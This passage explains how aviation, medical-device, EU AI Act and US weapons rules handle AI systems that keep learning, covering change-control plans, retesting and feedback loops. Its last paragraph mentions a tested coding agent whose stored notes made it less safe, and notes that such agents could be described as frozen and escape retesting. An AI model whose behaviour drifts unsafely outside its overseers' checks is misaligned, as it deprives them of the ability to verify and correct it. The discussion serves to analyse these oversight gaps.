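Even for decisions, a limit of 5 percent is far too loose to preserve the warehouse robot's test record. The robot makes 1,800 decisions on a trip, so almost every trip could include a changed one, and the engineers would need to count changed trips instead. Suppose an update stops the robot from braking for plastic curtains. The engineers could replay recordings of about 6,000 trips without curtains through both versions. If every command is identical, they can be 95 percent confident that the update changes fewer than one such trip in 2,000, and so adds at most 0.5 collisions per 1,000 trips to the old version's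 rate on trips without curtains. The fleet records that many trips in a few hours, and replaying them takes only computing time.

Retraining the whole network would almost certainly fail this check, because it would alter nearly every command slightly. The engineers would have a better chance if they left snapshot 14 unchanged and added a separate part that acts only when it detects a curtain. They would then need new test trips mainly for doorways with curtains and for anything the detector might mistake for a curtain.

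## What do regulators require of systems that keep learning?

The warehouse engineers could choose how to approve updates, but a company that builds aircraft, medical devices or weapons also has to satisfy an authority, which may want new evidence whenever the system changes. Much of what authorities have published about learning systems is guidance, plans and proposals, which companies are not legally required to follow.

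### Learned and learning AI in aircraft

The FAA's roadmap, signed in July 2024, divides AI according to whether it changes in operation. "Learned AI" stays the same in use, so its designer can gather evidence of its safety before anyone flies with it. The designer may train a new version on data recorded in service, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, meaning enough evidence that its risks are acceptable. The system can therefore change only as often as the designer can produce that evidence.

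The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the term "learning AI" for systems that keep changing in operation. Because nobody can qualify each version, the FAA wants the assurance to cover the learning process itself, but it hasn't worked out how. It suggests that these systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification. In 2024 it thought that regulators and industry might agree within three to five years on methods for safety-critical "learned AI", which is fixed before deployment. It expected learning AI to remain at the earliest stage of readiness for more than three years, and its timetable includes no guidance on learning AI.

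The roadmap creates no legal duties. Manufacturers are bound by the existing aircraft regulations, which require them to show that each system performs its intended function and that any failures have acceptable consequences. These regulations specify the result rather than the method, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for learned AI. A separate ban on learning in flight isn't needed, because a manufacturer that can't show how its system will behave after an update will have trouble meeting the existing rules.

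Freezing an aircraft's AI doesn't remove all the difficulties. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to the requirement it serves, but the FAA points out that they can't do this for a neural network with thousands of weights, even if the weights never change. The agency therefore wants companies to start with less dangerous uses, such as small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects.

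The FAA also has doubts about safeguards like the Simplex architecture. In its roadmap, it asks why a simple backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. This is easy to answer for the warehouse robot, whose backup can only brake and so can't deliver bins. It is harder to answer for an aircraft, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and its backup has to be able to fly it.

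The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into more detail but has no binding AI-specific rules yet. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its concept paper, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. It applies to models that are already frozen when EASA approves them and excludes models that learn in operation. EASA describes the guidance as neither definitive nor detailed, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

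In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). In June 2026, it published a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent.

Engineers can freeze an agent after reinforcement learning, as they did with GT Sophy. Adding reinforcement learning to the guidance could therefore help a company that trains an autopilot in a simulator and freezes it before the first flight, without providing a way to approve one that learns in flight. EASA's announcement doesn't mention learning in operation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) advised them to ask how an operator would detect drift and worsening performance after deployment. It also listed configuration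 control (keeping track of exactly which version is in use) as part of the evidence for an AI system.

### From locked algorithms to planned changes in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019) defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and doesn't change with use, and an adaptive algorithm as one that changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The AI devices that the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked, and manufacturers would probably need another review to change the algorithm.

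Reviewing each change separately creates a lot of work. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counts 53,315 supplementary applications for the 1,678 devices that had gone through the FDA's strictest approval process by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. These are medical devices of every kind, and most contain no AI.

The 2019 paper proposed that the FDA approve some changes in advance. It divided adaptation into learning, in which the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, in which the manufacturer releases the new version. In one example, an app helps dermatologists judge whether a skin lesion is cancerous. A separate copy learns from real-world images, and the manufacturer releases it only after testing shows that it has improved. The FDA called this adaptive, but it is a versioned update in the terms used for the warehouse robots.

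The FDA stressed that the paper wasn't even draft guidance and that the agency might need new legal powers to carry out the proposal in full. Congress provided them in 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. The FDA may now approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make changes consistent with the plan without another application.

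The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the standards for passing set in advance.
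- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and how the protocol will control the risks.

In a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines the patient's tissue. The description of modifications allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to detect cancers faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The impact assessment would have to consider, among other things, whether a faster model might miss more cancers.

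The manufacturer collects new images and retrains the model as the protocol requires. In testing, the new version processes images 20 percent faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's. The manufacturer records the change and releases the new version without asking the FDA again. If the accuracy had fallen below the set level, the plan would not have covered the change. The plan also does not cover using a different dose of the drug that makes the tissue visible, so the manufacturer has to submit a new application for that.

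Even a clear improvement can fall outside a plan. In another example from the 2019 paper, an alarm detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to reduce false alarms. Retraining leaves their rate unchanged, but the new version can predict instability 15 minutes ahead as reliably as the old version detected its onset. The manufacturer can't simply release the new version as a way of predicting emergencies, because the plan's tests were not designed for predictions and staff would use the alarm differently.

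A modified device can be "statistically equivalent" to the previous version and still perform slightly worse, so small losses could add up over a series of planned changes (bio-creep). The FDA limits this by having the manufacturer compare each modified version with the unmodified device. A similar rule applies between companies. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under that plan.

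Section 515C is binding law, but manufacturers don't have to submit a plan, and the guidance only recommends what to put in one. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". However, once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can skip a new review only if it follows the plan.

### Has the FDA authorised a device that keeps learning?

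The FDA's policy allows devices to keep learning after deployment. At a webinar, FDA staff confirmed that the guidance covers devices that update their models automatically, which they called "continuously learning or adaptive AI". They suggested that manufacturers set clear limits on what automatic updates can change, and strongly encouraged them to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

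A plan should state whether an update will go to every device or only some. Local updates could suit a product like Epic's sepsis model, but the manufacturer would need evidence for each hospital's version.

Carvalho found that only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 had a change plan. Having a plan doesn't mean that a device learns by itself. In the FDA's examples, the manufacturer retrains the model, tests it and decides whether to release it.

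There is no clear public example of an authorised device whose AI model retrains itself in use. The FDA's public list of AI devices can't settle whether one exists, because it doesn't show which devices are locked. The answer also depends on what counts as learning. Insulet's Omnipod 5, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in 2022, adjusts its baseline dose to the amount of insulin the patient has recently used, but it calculates the adjustment with a fixed rule. Engineers can test that rule on many simulated patients before release, which would be harder if the pump retrained a neural network.

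### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that entered into force in August 2024, though its requirements apply in stages. Its two provisions on continued learning cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many regulated products and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. For example, if doctors prevent sepsis by acting on a model's alert, the model could learn from that case as if the alert had been false. The Act sets no numerical limit on this risk and doesn't require developers to freeze the system.

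Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documents don't count as substantial. A single assessment can therefore cover a range of future changes, as with the FDA's change plans.

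The Act is much less specific than the FDA about what a plan should contain. It defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the requirements, or a change to the system's intended purpose. Carvalho complains that the Act has no clear definition, and this one does leave a lot open. A provider might write "the model will retrain on new data" or list each change with a test it has to pass, and Article 43(4) doesn't specify how much detail is enough. Article 96 requires the European Commission to produce guidelines on the subject.

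The FDA and the AI Act also differ on who checks the plan. FDA reviewers examine a medical device's change plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A company could therefore decide that its own plan is good enough and let its system start learning without outside approval, though authorities can still investigate later.

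Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The main duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

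Aviation is a partial exception. Article 108 requires the EU to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. The technical requirements include Article 15(4) on feedback loops but not Article 43(4), so a company can't rely on the Act to get planned changes to an aircraft system approved in advance and would need aviation rules that allowed this.

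### Retesting weapons after machine learning

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. It binds the whole department, including the armed forces, but the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

The directive requires realistic tests before the armed forces use an autonomous weapon, and more tests if the weapon later changes, including when machine learning changes its operating state. Testers must then check that the weapon still has its safety features and works as intended. They rerun earlier software tests and look for new operating states or new ways of moving between them.

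This approach works well for a system with a clear list of states, like the rover plans that Gordon verified, but is harder to apply to a neural network. Suppose a drone can search, track or attack, and further training makes it mistake some tractors for tanks. It would still have the same three states and move between them in the same order, so a test for new states alone would miss the error. Testers would also have to check which objects the drone attacks.

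The directive doesn't forbid weapons from learning in the field. But a drone that updated itself during a mission would be using an untested policy, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to retest after changes. The armed forces could instead let it record data during the mission, then retrain and test it at base. The directive doesn't specify how many tests are required. It also exempts cyber weapons, so an AI agent that the department used to break into computers would fall outside it, whether or not the agent kept learning.

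### A version, a range of changes or a learning process

| Rules | What the authority approves | Are they binding? | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One trained version at a time | The aircraft regulations are, but the AI roadmap isn't | How to show that a system is safe if it learns in flight |
| EU aviation | So far, models frozen before approval | The aircraft regulations are, but the AI specifications are only proposals | Learning in flight, and whether EASA could approve changes in advance |
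| US medical devices | One version, with a range of planned changes if the manufacturer asks for it | The law is, but the guidance isn't | How much evidence an automatic update needs |
| EU AI Act | One version and any changes planned at the first assessment, which the provider often carries out itself | Yes, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later | How detailed the plan has to be |
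| US weapons | A tested version, with new tests after changes | Only within the Department of Defense | How much testing is enough, and all cyber weapons |

The FDA comes closest to approving a learning process. If it authorised a plan with automatic updates, its reviewers wouldn't examine each new model before it was used on patients. They would rely on the protocol to reject bad models, so the protocol would need the same protection as any other automatic check against models that pass by luck and against gradual decline.

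These rules are easiest to apply when a system changes through retraining, and less clear when an agent's weights are fixed but its behaviour changes through memory. Under the FDA's 2019 definition, an algorithm is locked only if the same input always gives the same result. OpenAI's robot hand could respond differently to the same view of a cube depending on what had happened earlier, so it would be locked only if the input included its whole history. The FAA describes learned AI as static during operation and learning AI as adapting during operation, but the hand had static weights and still adapted to a broken joint. The AI Act refers to systems that "continue to learn" without defining the phrase.

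A company could therefore describe an agent as frozen even though its stored notes had made it less safe, as they did the coding agent Shao and colleagues tested. If such an agent were part of a medical device, the FDA could ask about its memory during the review. But most coding and customer-service agents are not medical devices, aircraft systems or weapons, and many don't count as high-risk under the AI Act. None of the rules in the table would require anyone to retest an agent outside these categories when its notes changed, or even when its developer retrained it.
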